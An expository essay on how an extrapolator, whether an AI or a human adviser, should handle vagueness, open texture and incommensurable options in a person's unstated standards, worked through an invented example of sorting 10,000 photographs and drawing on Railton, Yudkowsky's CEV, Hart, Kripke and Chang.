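# Vagueness and gaps in a person's implicit standards, and what an extrapolator should do with them

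## What an implicit standard is, and what it means to extrapolate it

A person's *implicit standard* is the set of criteria they judge by without having stated them. An editor strikes out a sentence as clumsy, and a parent decides that a film is too frightening for a six-year-old, but neither could give a rule that covers all the similar decisions they have made. The standard shows in the judgements the person has made and in those they would make about new cases. A *verdict* is what a standard gives for a particular case, such as "worth keeping" or "better than that one".

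Someone else often has to apply a person's standard, as when a niece clears out her late aunt's house and tries to keep what the aunt would have kept. An *extrapolator* is an AI system, human adviser or fixed procedure that works out what a person's implicit standard implies about cases the person has not judged. Sooner or later an extrapolator meets a *gap*, a case on which the standard appears to give no verdict. Philosophers disagree about whether there is really no verdict in such cases or there is one that nobody knows, and what the extrapolator should do depends partly on which view is right.

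A person can have a standard without being able to state it. For example, English speakers say "a big red barn" and wince at "a red big barn", yet few of them could give the rule for ordering adjectives. We can credit them with a standard, and not just a string of reactions, because their reactions are consistent. They reject the same phrases next week, and they largely agree about phrases they have never heard before. They also notice slips in their own speech, which means they are comparing what they said with something other than what they said.

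A standard of this kind also applies to cases its owner has not considered. Arbital's *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, explains this by comparing moral judgement with counting. A person looking at a beach does not know how many grains of sand are on it, but there is one correct count, even if nobody counts them or somebody miscounts. On this view, a person's standard is a far more complicated function of the same sort. The person applies it imperfectly and does not know most of its outputs.

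Counting is an easy case, though, because every sum has an answer. Any finite set of judgements fits more than one rule, and those rules give different answers in some cases the person hasn't judged. A reader of *abstracted idealized dynamics*, a blog post in which the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky defended the computational picture, asked what determines which computation a person is referring to, and whether this isn't "radically underdetermined". If a person's dispositions also fit more than one rule, the standard fixes some answers that nobody has worked out and leaves others open.

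### Evidence, idealization, predicted verdict

An everyday example from Arbital shows all the parts of an extrapolation. A friend asks for orange juice from the refrigerator. There is none, but there is lemonade, so the helper brings that. The evidence is the request, plus whatever the helper knows of the friend's tastes. The *idealization* is the imagined, improved version of the person whose judgements the extrapolator tries to predict. Here, it is the same friend, who now also knows what is in the refrigerator. The predicted verdict is that this better-informed friend would ask for lemonade.

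Evidence of a person's implicit standard comes from their past judgements and their dispositions to judge. The record of past judgements is solid but short, and it includes decisions the person made when tired or in a hurry. Dispositions cover far more cases, including ones the person has never encountered, but an extrapolator cannot observe them directly and has to infer them from the record and from what the person says.

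Without idealization, an extrapolator would reproduce the person's mistakes along with their standard. How much to improve the person is harder to say. Arbital lists three kinds of improvement: more knowledge, more arguments considered, and better self-knowledge, with some added self-control. Someone bent on revenge against a rival family might give it up after a long conversation about what revenge does to societies. Someone who campaigns to outlaw green shoes, supposedly out of kindness, might stop after seeing how much bitterness towards the wearers lay behind the campaign. Both examples go well beyond the lemonade example. The more the extrapolator changes the person, the less obvious it is that the verdict still belongs to the original person, and some philosophers deny that any one idealization has more authority than its rivals.

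The verdict is a prediction about what a hypothetical person would decide. The closest we can come to testing it is to give the actual person the missing information and see what they decide. This works for a simple choice, such as whether to drink lemonade, but less well when the decision would take a lifetime of reflection.

### Ideal advisers

Philosophers appealed to improved versions of people long before AI researchers did. *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV* (2013), by Luke Muehlhauser and the pseudonymous crazy88, traces the idea to Henry Sidgwick. In 1874 Sidgwick considered the proposal that a man's future good is what he would now desire if he accurately foresaw the consequences of every action open to him. But it may be good for someone going to the cinema to look up the session times, even though a fully informed version of that person would already know them and have no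 desire to look. To avoid this problem, later writers asked what the improved person would advise the actual one to want, and their theories became known as ideal-adviser theories.

Peter Railton developed the best-known version in *Moral Realism* (1986). He imagines A+, an idealized version of a person A who has complete and vivid knowledge of himself and his surroundings, unlimited powers of imagination, and faultless reasoning about means. Railton asks what A+ would want A to want if A+ were to find himself in A's actual condition. In his example, a traveller named Lonnie feels wretched and craves a glass of milk. Lonnie doesn't know that he is dehydrated and that milk would make him worse. Lonnie-Plus does know, and would want Lonnie to drink clear fluids. Loosely, a person's good is whatever he would want himself to seek if he "knew what he were doing".

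On Railton's account, clear fluids are good for Lonnie because of facts about his present constitution and circumstances, not because Lonnie-Plus would choose them. Those facts also explain Lonnie-Plus's choice, which is why the choice can indicate what is good for Lonnie. Railton admits that giving Lonnie-Plus so much new information could alter the psychology being studied. He notes that even ordinary reflection on one's preferences tends to shift them. Zhuang (2025) argues in *An Objection to Railton's Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value* that the account can hardly achieve all its goals.

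David Lewis's *Dispositional theories of value* (1999, first published in 1989) states the general idea that values are exactly those things we would be "disposed, under ideal conditions, to value". Lewis recognized that this leaves much to specify, including what valuing is, which conditions count as ideal and who "we" are. His theory makes value depend on human attitudes without making anyone infallible about it. Similarly, Lonnie's implicit standard is his own, but he can be wrong about it.

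The philosopher David Sobel objected in 1994 to the idea of a single ideal adviser. A person's outlook changes over time, he argued, so there is a fully informed self for each moment, and these selves may give conflicting advice. Muehlhauser and crazy88 consider a reply in which an AI system simulates many versions of the person and lets them vote and trade like a parliament. They concede that this may be inadequate as a definition of what is good for someone, but think it more plausible as a way to discover what is good for them.

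### Coherent Extrapolated Volition

That difference between defining and finding out separates the ideal-adviser theories from the proposal that brought extrapolation into AI research. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) wanted a goal that one could safely give to an extremely powerful AI. He began with a man called Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he guesses that the diamond is there, when it is actually in box B. Fred makes a *decision* for box A, but what Yudkowsky calls his *volition* is for box B. The "dynamic" is the procedure that takes knowledge of Fred as input and produces an account of his volition. Yudkowsky acknowledged that in 2004 the term stood for "something complicated".

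For humanity as a whole, Yudkowsky proposed that the AI act on "our wish if we knew more, thought faster", were closer to the people we want to be and had grown up farther together. The proposal is called "coherent" extrapolated volition because the AI would act only where the extrapolated wishes of many people strongly agree. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* later described the idealized people more plainly, as people who knew everything the AI knew, could consider all the arguments as fast as it could, and had perfect self-knowledge and better self-control.

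Yudkowsky also named three quantities that describe how an extrapolation can go badly. He called them "ad hoc" and expected to replace them, but they remain useful.

*Spread* describes "cases where your extrapolated volition becomes unpredictable, intractable, or random". For example, a person might have a 30% chance of wanting a banana tomorrow, rather than predictably wanting one.

*Muddle* is his measure of "self-contradiction, inconsistency" and of situations where you are "damned if you do and damned if you don't". For example, a person might not want a banana if given one, but would complain indignantly if denied one.

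*Distance* depends on "how difficult it would be to explain your volition" to your present self, and on the extent to which the extrapolation proceeded "by firm steps". At a short distance, you would readily agree with the volition once someone explained it. At a medium distance, you would need long education and argument first, and at a long distance, you would find the volition "blankly incomprehensible".

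Yudkowsky allowed one person helping another to extrapolate only a short distance. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, his decision stands. Yudkowsky wanted the AI to grow more cautious as distance, muddle and spread increase, and these should weaken a "do this" faster than a "don't". When spread and muddle are too high, the young AI "does not guess" but leaves the problem pending and calls a programmer, or shuts down in a controlled way.

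Recent work on alignment keeps only part of this. *Position* (2026), subtitled *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws*, also aims for an idealized target rather than what people's choices reveal, but objects that Yudkowsky's criterion of correctness "requires solving the whole extrapolation problem". *Positive Alignment* (2026) treats his proposal as a precursor but does not assume that human flourishing extrapolates to a coherent endpoint. Neither objection much weakens the case for small-scale extrapolation, as in the refrigerator example, because an assistant with one user and one task doesn't need agreement among billions of people. It can still encounter spread and muddle in that user.

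### Uncomputed, unknowable or absent

Yudkowsky defined spread by what the predictor fails to foresee, so the term covers quite different situations, and this matters for everything to do with gaps. In his example of a 30% chance of wanting a banana, the outcome may depend on variables that are quantum-random, fixed but unknown, or too hard to compute.

An extrapolator may have its evidence and a chosen idealization but still have no verdict on some case. There may be an answer that more thought would produce, as with the product of two long numbers that nobody has multiplied yet. There may be an answer that no amount of thought or evidence could reveal. Or there may be no answer, because nothing in the person's judgements, dispositions or circumstances settles the case. The record of past judgements can look the same in all three situations, and the dispute over gaps is about which one holds.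 This matters in practice because further computation helps only in the first situation, and a guess can be wrong only in the first two.

Existing accounts of extrapolation differ on whether it always has an answer. For Arbital, what is right is a constant, fixed for each person at each moment, and everyone remains uncertain about it because nobody can run the full extrapolation. On this view, an answer always exists. Railton was less sure. He accepted that A+ might find several sets of wants equally appealing, which he thought harmless. He called it a more serious question whether the description of A+, or human psychology itself, is definite enough to yield an answer. He tentatively replied that people have fairly definite views about how a small change in belief would alter someone's desires, and that a large change is a series of small ones. This reply works only if the order of learning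 makes no difference, which he admitted was "a big 'if'". If order does matter, two equally well-informed versions of Lonnie could want different things for him.

In *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, Joe Carlsmith writes that AI systems will have to extend human concepts to cases unlike any that people have dealt with, and he doubts that there is always one objectively correct extension. People may still want the extension to follow their own method, even if they have no clear sense of what that method is. Some questions may have no answer, such as whether a self-copying pattern in a computer simulation is alive. Carlsmith adds that such a question may matter less, because the features that make the case doubtful tend to remove what people valued in the clear cases. That is plausible for simulated patterns, but it will not hold everywhere, and a photograph collection is a counterexample.

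### Mara's photographs

Mara, an invented person, has 10,000 photographs. She wants an assistant, a piece of software, to keep the ones "worth keeping" and delete the rest. She has judged 200 herself and cannot say what rule she followed. Two features account for her choices. One is the quality of the picture, *Q*, which covers things like focus, light and composition. The other is its memory value, *M*, or how much it matters to her as a reminder of people and events. Both run from 0 to 10, and each photograph has the score

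(1 − *w*)*Q* + *wM*,

where *w* is the weight she gives to memory. She keeps a photograph if its score reaches a threshold *t*.

Her 200 judgements fit any *w* from 0.4 to 0.6 and any *t* from 4.5 to 5.5. At all of those weights, every photograph she kept scores at least 5.5 and every one she deleted scores below 4.5, so she has never had to judge one in between.

The 200 judgements are the assistant's evidence. A modest idealization of Mara would have enough time to look at all 10,000 photographs and would judge the last as carefully as the first. If we assume for now that the assistant reads *Q* and *M* correctly, many of the other 9,800 photographs are easy to decide. One with *Q* = 9 and *M* = 7 scores 8.2 if *w* is 0.4 and 7.8 if *w* is 0.6, so it stays. One with *Q* = 3 and *M* = 2 scores between 2.4 and 2.6, so it goes. Mara's standard settles both cases even though she hasn't judged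 either photograph.

Four other cases are harder:

- A photograph has *Q* = 5 and *M* = 5.
- Two frames show the same scene, and Mara took them a second apart.
- Her album has one place left, and the candidates are a fine landscape (*Q* = 9, *M* = 2) and a blurred last portrait of her grandmother (*Q* = 2, *M* = 8).
- Among the files is a machine-made picture of an event that nobody photographed.

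## Borderline cases and new situations

The photograph with *Q* = 5 and *M* = 5 scores 5 whatever weight Mara gives to memory. She keeps it if her threshold is 4.8 and deletes it if her threshold is 5.2, and her 200 judgements fit both thresholds. "Worth keeping" is a vague term, and this photograph is a *borderline case*, meaning that the term neither clearly applies to it nor clearly fails to apply.

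Some cases are borderline only relative to one method of settling them. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness*, a mother cannot tell by looking whether her son is obese, so she calculates his body mass index, and if that leaves doubt she tries a weight-for-height chart. The boy is an *absolute* borderline case only if no possible method would settle the question. In 1902, the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce wrote that such uncertainty arises "because the speaker's habits of language were indeterminate", not because the interpreter is ignorant. Mara's photograph is borderline relative to her 200 judgements, but it is an absolute borderline case only if nothing else about her settles it, including what she would decide if she looked at it.

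### The sorites paradox

Vague terms give rise to an ancient puzzle, the *sorites* (from the Greek for "heap"), which is usually credited to Eubulides in the fourth century BC. Suppose the assistant lines up 81 of Mara's photographs. In each one *Q* and *M* are equal, so the score is that same number at any weight. Photograph 1 scores 9.0, each later one scores 0.1 less than the one before, and photograph 81 scores 1.0. Mara cannot see any difference between neighbours. The argument then runs:

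1. Photograph 1 is worth keeping.
2. If any photograph in the series is worth keeping, so is the next.
3. Therefore, photograph 81 is worth keeping.

The conclusion is false, since Mara's judgements rule out everything below 4.5. But premise 1 is obvious, and premise 2 seems to follow from what "worth keeping" means. A difference too small to notice should not turn a good photograph into a bad one, a feature of vague terms that philosophers call *tolerance*. The reasoning takes 80 steps, each of which infers "B" from "A" and "if A, then B".

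Every response to the paradox has a drawback. Someone who denies premise 1 has to say that no photograph is worth keeping and, by the same argument, that there are no heaps and no bald people. Accepting the conclusion means that nothing is worth deleting. Rejecting the reasoning means giving up one of the simplest forms of inference, or holding that it becomes unreliable over a long chain of steps. Some logicians reject the reasoning by appealing to degrees of truth, but as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* (1997) notes, they then need to explain what a degree of truth is and why a sentence has one number and not another.

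Most philosophers therefore reject premise 2. The logician George Boolos found a reason to reject it that doesn't depend on small steps: it also implies that if photograph 1 is worth keeping, so is photograph 81. The difficulty is that, in ordinary logic, if premise 2 is false, some photograph in the series is worth keeping and the next one isn't. So a line somewhere between photograph 36, which scores 5.5, and photograph 47, which scores 4.4, separates two pictures that Mara cannot tell apart. Epistemicists and supervaluationists both accept that there is a line, but epistemicists hold that nobody can know where it is, while supervaluationists deny that it is in any particular place.

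Asking Mara about each photograph in turn would not reveal the line. She has to switch from "keep" to "delete" somewhere, but the philosopher Diana Raffman suggested in 1994 that switching changes a speaker's dispositions, so that the speaker would then reject some items she had just accepted. If so, Mara might switch at photograph 43 going forward through the series and at photograph 39 going back. An assistant would be wrong to record either number as her threshold, because each depends on the order in which it asked the questions.

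The threshold is only one source of vagueness here. Égré (2026), in *Vagueness*, points out that terms such as "good" and "intelligent" also leave open which qualities count and how to weigh them. A photograph with *Q* = 8 and *M* = 2 scores 5.6 if *w* is 0.4 and 4.4 if *w* is 0.6. With any threshold in her range, Mara would keep it at the lower weight and delete it at the higher one, so fixing her threshold at exactly 5 would not settle whether she keeps it.

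In a real person, the edges of the range would be less sharp than 4.5 and 5.5. We are as unsure when twilight begins as when day ends, and most philosophers conclude that the term "borderline case" itself has borderline cases.

### Ambiguity, generality and context

An unclear instruction may be ambiguous rather than vague. If Mara asks for pictures of "the children", she may mean her sons and daughters, who are now in their forties, or people who are still young, and she can say which she meant. She has no such answer about whether a boy of fifteen is still a child, because she never had a cut-off in mind. She could choose one, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy she would then be taking a liberty with the word, not reporting what it meant. Égré classifies vagueness as a form of ambiguity in which a word has many precise readings that lie close together, such as "taller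 than 185 cm" and "taller than 186 cm" for "tall". Even on that classification, people who say "tall" have seldom chosen one of these readings, though they usually know whether they meant the animal when they say "bat".

A general term can cover many different things and still leave no doubt about which things it covers, as "prime number" does. If Mara asks the assistant to keep one picture from each holiday, she has deliberately left the choice open, and any picture will do.

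Many terms also depend on context. A picture that counts as sharp for a shot of a running dog would count as blurred for a shot of a church. Once we know that Mara is comparing it with other pictures of running dogs, we know which standard applies, but some pictures will still be borderline by that standard.

### A promise to vote for Mary

Moral terms are vague too, and their unclear cases can matter a great deal. J. Robert G. Williams's *Indeterminate Oughts* (2017) adapts an example in which you may have promised, at a party, to vote for Mary as party president. You then learn that her rival Fred has much better policies. In the original example, you cannot remember whether you promised. In Williams's version, you remember every word, but your words were ambiguous and you were a borderline case of being too drunk to make a binding promise. You know all the relevant facts, but they do not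 settle whether you promised. If you ought to vote for Mary only if you promised, they do not settle how you ought to vote either.

Williams traces moral indeterminacy to several sources. The simplest is a vague word in a moral principle. A ban on killing innocent people, for example, is vague because "killing", "innocent" and "person" are vague. But even an exact moral code would not remove the problem, because people make promises in vague words. Someone who promises his family not to work at weekends has made his duty depend on what counts as work. Similarly, if Mara promised her sister to keep "all the wedding pictures", the assistant has to decide whether that includes a picture of the car park, even if Mara's own standard is exact.

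Indeterminacy can also arise in how moral considerations combine. In another of Williams's cases, you can give a bag of goods to either a charity for homeless people or an arts charity. Williams holds that even if you know exactly how much good each gift would do, there is no fact about how much art is worth sparing someone a night of sleeping rough, although the philosopher Ruth Chang disputes that this is indeterminacy. Williams adds that morality lets people give their own interests more or less weight. Risking your own life to save a child is heroic, but pushing someone else into the same danger is assault. If it were indeterminate whether some future person would be you, it could be indeterminate which of these you were doing.

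What you should do can be determinate even when a relevant fact is not. For example, a moral code might include a rule that borderline promises never bind, in which case you should vote for Fred. Williams doubts that such rules could remove all the gaps, because moral terms have sorites series of their own, such as the number of lies an honest person may tell or the amount of blood one may take from somebody without acting wrongly. Each series starts with something clearly permissible and ends with something clearly wrong, and no single step seems to make the difference. A rule about borderline cases would need to specify where those cases begin.

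### Open texture

A term can also be clear in every case that has come up and still be unclear in a new one. In "Verifiability" (1945), the philosopher Friedrich Waismann imagined finding a cat that later grows to a gigantic size or comes back to life after dying. He asked whether we should call it a cat with extraordinary properties or a new species. He also imagined a substance that looks like gold and passes every chemical test for it but gives off a new kind of radiation. He admitted that such things do not happen, but they might, and no definition anticipates all of them.

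In *Open Texture and Analyticity*, Shapiro and Roberts (2019) say that a term has what Waismann called *open texture* if there could be an object for which neither the term's established use nor the facts about the object determine whether the term applies. Waismann thought that more accurate rules could remedy vagueness. For example, we can agree to call a man tall if he is at least 1.835 metres, because we know what kind of line we need to draw. But with open texture, we do not know in advance where the doubt will come from.

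Many philosophers would now reject the example of gold. On their view, "gold" refers to whatever shares the underlying nature of the samples we have, so chemistry can discover whether the strange substance is gold, and nobody has to decide. Shapiro and Roberts take no side on this, but they point out that people classify for many purposes. A cook groups tomatoes with lettuce, while a botanist groups them with oranges. The philosophers' view of gold is of little use to Mara, because no science studies the underlying nature of what she finds worth keeping.

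### Vehicles in the park

Courts face the same problem. In *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals* (1958), the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart imagined a rule against taking a vehicle into a public park. The rule plainly applies to a car, but it is unclear whether it applies to bicycles, roller skates, toy cars or aeroplanes. Hart concluded that a general word has a core of settled meaning and a "penumbra" of debatable cases, and that in the penumbra whoever applies the rule must make a decision "which is not dictated to him".

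In *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961), Hart gave two reasons why no rule-maker can avoid leaving some cases undecided. People cannot foresee every combination of facts, so their aims are incomplete too. In his example, the people who banned vehicles from a park had decided that peace there mattered more than motorists' convenience. They had never considered a child with an electric toy car, so they had not decided whether peace mattered more than the child's fun. When the child turns up, someone has to choose, and the choice makes the original aim more definite. A rigid definition of "vehicle" could settle everything in advance, but Hart thought this meant deciding "in the dark" about cases nobody had yet seen.

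Hart borrowed the phrase "open texture" from Waismann and changed its use. *H. L. A. Hart and the "Open Texture" of Language* argues that his case for judicial discretion rests mainly on the policy view that some questions are better left for later, whatever the nature of language. Lon Fuller, Hart's colleague and critic, denied that the words of a rule ever settle a case by themselves, as Schauer (2008) recounts in *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park*. His counterexample was a rule banning vehicles from a park, applied to a military truck that local people want to set up there as a war memorial. The truck is certainly a vehicle, but few would think the rule was meant to exclude it.

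An extrapolator often has less to go on than Hart's judge, because it may have only examples and no rule. Hart describes a boy who watches his father take off his hat in church and is told to do the same. The example alone doesn't show whether it matters which hand he uses or whether the hat goes under the seat, but the boy copes because he knows what adults care about on such occasions. Mara's 200 judgements are also examples, and the assistant has to work out which features of the photographs mattered to her.

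Ronald Dworkin (1978), in *No Right Answer?*, defended the opposite view, that hard cases do have right answers, and rejected the argument that vague language shows otherwise. He argued that a vague word in a statute need not make the law as a whole vague, because the law also contains principles. A standard example, also used in Pomona College's *Hart on Judicial Interpretation*, is the man who murdered his grandfather and then claimed his inheritance. The statute on wills would have allowed the claim, but the court refused it on the principle that no one should profit from his own wrongdoing.

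Dworkin compared a judge to a writer adding a chapter to a novel that others began. The new chapter must fit what they wrote and make the whole novel as good as possible. Similarly, the judge looks for a principle that fits and justifies the earlier decisions. Legal Planet's *Dworkin Does Dallas* (2013) describes the idea as attractive because it combines freedom with constraint, but questions how much it contributes.

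Dworkin's argument gives an extrapolator good reason not to declare a gap too early. Mara has commitments beyond the pattern in her 200 judgements, and one of them may settle a photograph that the scores leave open. But they may not settle every case. Her judgements and other commitments provide much less to draw on than a mature legal system's centuries of decisions and principles, and two principles may fit all of them equally well. Dworkin's judge would then ask which principle gives the better justification, but an assistant that did the same would be relying on its own view of what makes a photograph collection good.

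### When features come apart

A new case does not always reveal a gap in a person's standard. Suppose a cousin sends Mara a photograph taken from a drone, and none of the 200 was taken from the air. If its quality is 9 and its memory value is 7, it stays, like any other photograph with those scores, because the viewpoint doesn't affect how her standard applies.

The machine-made picture is harder because its memory value is unclear. Suppose it shows her grandmother's eightieth birthday party, which nobody photographed, and its quality is 7. Every picture among the 200 that reminded Mara of an event was also a record of that event, made by a camera that was there, so she has never had to consider which of these she valued. If *M* measures how strongly a picture reminds her of people and events, this one might have *M* = 7, which gives it a score of 7 at any weight. If *M* counts only genuine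 records, it has *M* = 0 and scores between 2.8 and 4.2. The picture is kept on the first reading and deleted on the second, wherever the threshold falls in her range.

The word "mother" has a similar history. People could once safely assume that the woman who produced the ovum also carried the child. Once medicine separated the two roles, it became fruitless to ask which woman was the "real" mother, because the earlier use of the word didn't settle the question. Shapiro and Roberts observe that open texture often appears when something speakers took for granted turns out to be false. They say people can respond by deciding the new cases one way or the other, letting the word take on more than one sense, or coining new terms such as "gestational mother".

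The AI researcher Stuart Armstrong called a broader version of this problem *model splintering* in 2020. A designer describes a goal using the features of an imperfect model of the world, and the description works as long as those features occur together as they did in the cases the designer considered. In a new environment, or under a more detailed model, the features no longer occur together, and the goal becomes undefined or, worse, continues to track the wrong feature. An assistant that had learned to recognize "pictures that remind Mara of her family" would keep the birthday picture without detecting the change.

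An image classifier learns from labelled examples and gives each new image a probability of belonging to each class. Égré relates open texture to cases where even the most probable class gets a very low probability, so the image seems to belong nowhere. Checking for such low probabilities would help detect an image unlike anything in the collection. It would probably miss a convincing picture of a birthday party, which looks like hundreds of others and could receive a confident "keep". For that picture, the assistant needs to know how it was made and notice that this might matter to Mara.

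How we read *M* might not matter for every machine-made picture. Suppose a picture's quality is only 2, and its memory value is either 2 or 0 depending on the reading. It then scores at most 2, so it is removed under both readings. Mara's standard already settles this case, although she has never said what she thinks of machine-made pictures.

### Plus and quus

A sceptic could argue that even the drone photograph is not settled. In *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), the philosopher Saul Kripke imagined someone who has never added numbers as large as 57. Asked for 68 + 57, she answers 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" she always meant *quus*, a function that gives the ordinary sum when both numbers are below 57 and gives 5 otherwise. All her past answers fit quus as well as addition, so the sceptic asks what fact about her makes 125 the right answer rather than 5.

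The same argument applies to Mara. Perhaps her rule is to keep the photographs that score well among the 200 she has judged and those that score badly among the other 9,800. Her record fits this rule. If nothing about her excludes such rules, her past judgements never settle a new case, and there is no answer for an extrapolator to find.

One reply appeals to dispositions. Mara *would* keep the drone photograph if she saw it, and the person in Kripke's example would answer 125. Kripke objected that dispositions are finite, while addition covers numbers too long for anyone to read in a lifetime. This matters less for Mara, who has only 10,000 photographs. His more serious objection is that people are also disposed to make mistakes. If Mara would delete a fine portrait late at night because she was tired, we want to say that she had misapplied her standard, but a list of what she would do doesn't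 distinguish mistakes from correct uses of the standard. We can instead consult her dispositions when she is rested and attentive, but then we have to say which conditions count as good without defining them as the conditions in which she applies her standard correctly.

Another reply, which David Lewis developed in 1983, is that some rules are more *natural* than others. Addition follows a real pattern in the numbers, while quus has an arbitrary exception. When several rules fit what a person does, the most natural one is the best candidate for what she means. This eliminates the rule that reverses itself after 200 photographs and explains why nobody would take it seriously as an account of Mara's taste.

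Together these replies answer the sceptic well enough for the drone photograph, since the rules that fit Mara's judgements and dispositions without arbitrary exceptions all keep it. They help much less in choosing between a weight of 0.4 and a weight of 0.6. Neither is more natural, and 0.5 looks simpler only because of the scales we chose for *Q* and *M*. The philosopher W. V. O. Quine made a similar point about personal identity. "The same person" might mean "the same body" or "the same memories". Both rules are natural, and both fit everything we have said so far, because in ordinary life a person's body and memories stay together. "Reminds me of the party" and "is a record of the party" are equally natural too. If Mara's dispositions favour neither, the assistant still has to worry about the birthday picture, but not about the thousands of ordinary photographs around it.

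## Ties, incommensurable options and parity

Mara's album has one place left, and the assistant must fill it with either the landscape (*Q* = 9, *M* = 2) or the blurred last portrait of her grandmother (*Q* = 2, *M* = 8). Her threshold can't settle the choice, because both pictures might pass it and she wants the better one. At a weight of *w*, the landscape scores 9 − 7*w* and the portrait scores 2 + 6*w*. The landscape leads 6.2 to 4.4 if *w* is 0.4, but the portrait leads 5.6 to 4.8 if *w* is 0.6. They tie only if *w* is exactly 7/13, or about 0.54. We assume that nothing else about Mara narrows the range of weights.

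The two frames she took a second apart are much easier to choose between. They have the same *Q* and the same *M*, so they score the same at every weight. This makes them a *tie*, meaning that they are exactly equally good by her standard and any improvement to one makes it better than the other. If the assistant can raise the quality of one frame by 0.2, that frame's score rises by 0.08 to 0.12, depending on the weight, and the assistant should keep it.

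The same improvement does not settle the choice between the landscape and the album. With a quality of 9.2, the landscape scores 9.2 − 7.2*w*. It leads the album by 6.32 to 4.4 at the lower weight and trails it by 4.88 to 5.6 at the higher one. Two options are *incommensurable* when neither is better and they are not equally good. A review of *Value Incommensurability*, a 2022 collection edited by Henrik Andersson and Anders Herlitz, lists five terms that philosophers use for similar phenomena, and some writers use "incommensurable" only for things that have no common scale of measurement.

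Standard theories of rational choice rule out such pairs by assuming *completeness*: for any two options *x* and *y*, *x* is at least as good as *y*, *y* is at least as good as *x*, or both. If both hold, the options tie, and if only one holds, one option is better. With an incommensurable pair, neither holds. Completeness and transitivity together let us put any finite set of options in a single ranking and give each one a number. An assistant that stores one score for each photograph has therefore assumed completeness before learning anything about Mara.

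### The small-improvement argument

The test with the improved landscape is an instance of a well-known argument. Ronald de Sousa introduced it in 1974, and Joseph Raz used it in 1986 to argue that some values are incommensurable. Chang (2002), in *The Possibility of Parity*, calls it the small-improvement argument. Applied to the album, it runs:

1. The landscape is neither better nor worse than the portrait.
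2. The improved landscape is better than the original landscape.
3. The improved landscape is not better than the portrait.
4. Therefore, the landscape and the portrait are not equally good either.

The conclusion follows because, if the two pictures were equally good, anything better than the landscape would also be better than the portrait. Derek Parfit argued in the same way that some comparisons are only rough, so two options can be "roughly equal" without being exactly equal.

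One objection to Premise 1, which the legal philosopher Donald Regan made to Raz, is that one option may really be better but the comparison is too hard for us to see it. Chang answers with a case where ignorance seems unlikely. Someone tastes a cup of coffee and a cup of jasmine tea and finds that neither tastes better to her. A slightly more fragrant tea would taste better to her than the first tea, but still not better than the coffee. She has all the relevant information, and she is the authority on what tastes better to her. Jeff McMahan suggested that her memory of the coffee might be fading by the time she tastes the tea. Chang replied that the example could use two dresses instead, since a person can look at both at once.

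Mara can also lay her two photographs side by side. That may show her which she likes better today, but which one belongs in the album is a wider question that may depend on what she will want to look at in ten years. For questions of that sort, Chang describes a hiring committee that studies the work of two philosophers, Aye and Bea, in great detail and concludes that neither has shown more talent. She argues that the committee has positive evidence for this conclusion, and that anyone who thinks such committees are always mistaken should explain the mistake. That seems fair, although the committee's evidence rules out a large difference in talent better than it rules out a very small one.

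Chang also has a version of the argument that doesn't rely on any particular judgement. Imagine a smooth series of landscapes. The best has *Q* = 9 and *M* = 4, and it scores higher than the portrait at every weight in Mara's range. *M* falls gradually to 2, then *Q* falls gradually to 5, where the landscape scores lower at every weight. Suppose that a step of a certain small size along this series never turns a landscape that is worse than the portrait into one that is better. Then some landscape in the middle must be neither better nor worse than the portrait. Nor can it be exactly as good, because then the landscape half a step up would be better than the portrait and the one half a step down would be worse, and these two are only one step apart.

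Stephen Schiffer and Richard Warner questioned premise 2 in one of Chang's examples. An extra $1,000 a year may make a job in law better as a legal career without making it better as a career. Chang avoids the problem by comparing two legal careers. The album raises a related worry, because a sharper picture is not always better, and a misty landscape might lose its charm. We can set this aside in Mara's case, since by her standard more quality raises the score at any weight in her range.

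The objection to premise 3 has proved the most important. It may be neither true nor false that the improved landscape is better than the portrait. In that case we can say only that it is not *clearly* better, and premise 1 needs the same correction. The weakened premises support only the conclusion that none of the three relations clearly holds. Chang accepts that the argument alone can't rule out this kind of indeterminacy. The argument shows that the two pictures do not clearly tie, but it leaves open whether they are incomparable, related in some other way, or a borderline case of "better than".

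### Parity and the chaining argument

Most philosophers have concluded that two things are *incomparable* if neither is better and they are not equally good. Chang rejects this inference because it assumes what she calls the Trichotomy Thesis, that if two things are comparable, one must be better or they must be equally good. The thesis is weaker than completeness, which says that this is true of *all* pairs. People who believe in incomparability reject completeness but keep the Trichotomy Thesis, while Chang rejects both. She points out that someone who had only the ideas of better and worse would wrongly call two equally good things incomparable, and we may be missing a relation too. She calls this relation *parity*, and says that two things are "on a par" when they are comparable but neither is better and they are not equally good.

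Chang's main argument for parity is the chaining argument. Suppose Mozart is neither more creative than Michelangelo, nor less creative, nor equally creative. Mozart is clearly more creative than Talentlessi, an imaginary and very bad sculptor, so those two are comparable. We can imagine a line of sculptors from Talentlessi to Michelangelo, each slightly different from the next in a single respect. Chang finds it hard to believe that such a small difference could make two very different artists incomparable if they were comparable before. If it can't, Mozart is comparable with every sculptor in the line, including Michelangelo. Since none of the three usual relations holds between Mozart and Michelangelo, there must be a fourth, which Chang calls parity.

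The same argument works for the album. The portrait is better at every weight than a badly underexposed landscape with *Q* = 1 and *M* = 2, so the two are comparable. If the landscape's quality then rises to 9 in steps of 0.1, someone who thinks that pictures are comparable only when all the weights agree has to say that comparability suddenly disappears as the quality passes 6. Chang would ask how an increase of 0.1 could make the two pictures incomparable.

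Chang limits the principle to cases where we can balance one consideration against another. Suppose we refuse to balance one person's welfare against another's, and call a situation better only if somebody gains and nobody loses. If two people's welfare is (10, 9) in one situation and (9, 10) in another, the situations are incomparable. Raising the 9 in the second to 10 makes it (10, 10), which is better than the first, so a small change makes the situations comparable. Chang also accepts that a long series of small changes may bring in a new consideration. For example, a salary that rises far enough makes someone a member of the upper class. She needs only one series in which this doesn't happen, and the series of sculptors seems to be one.

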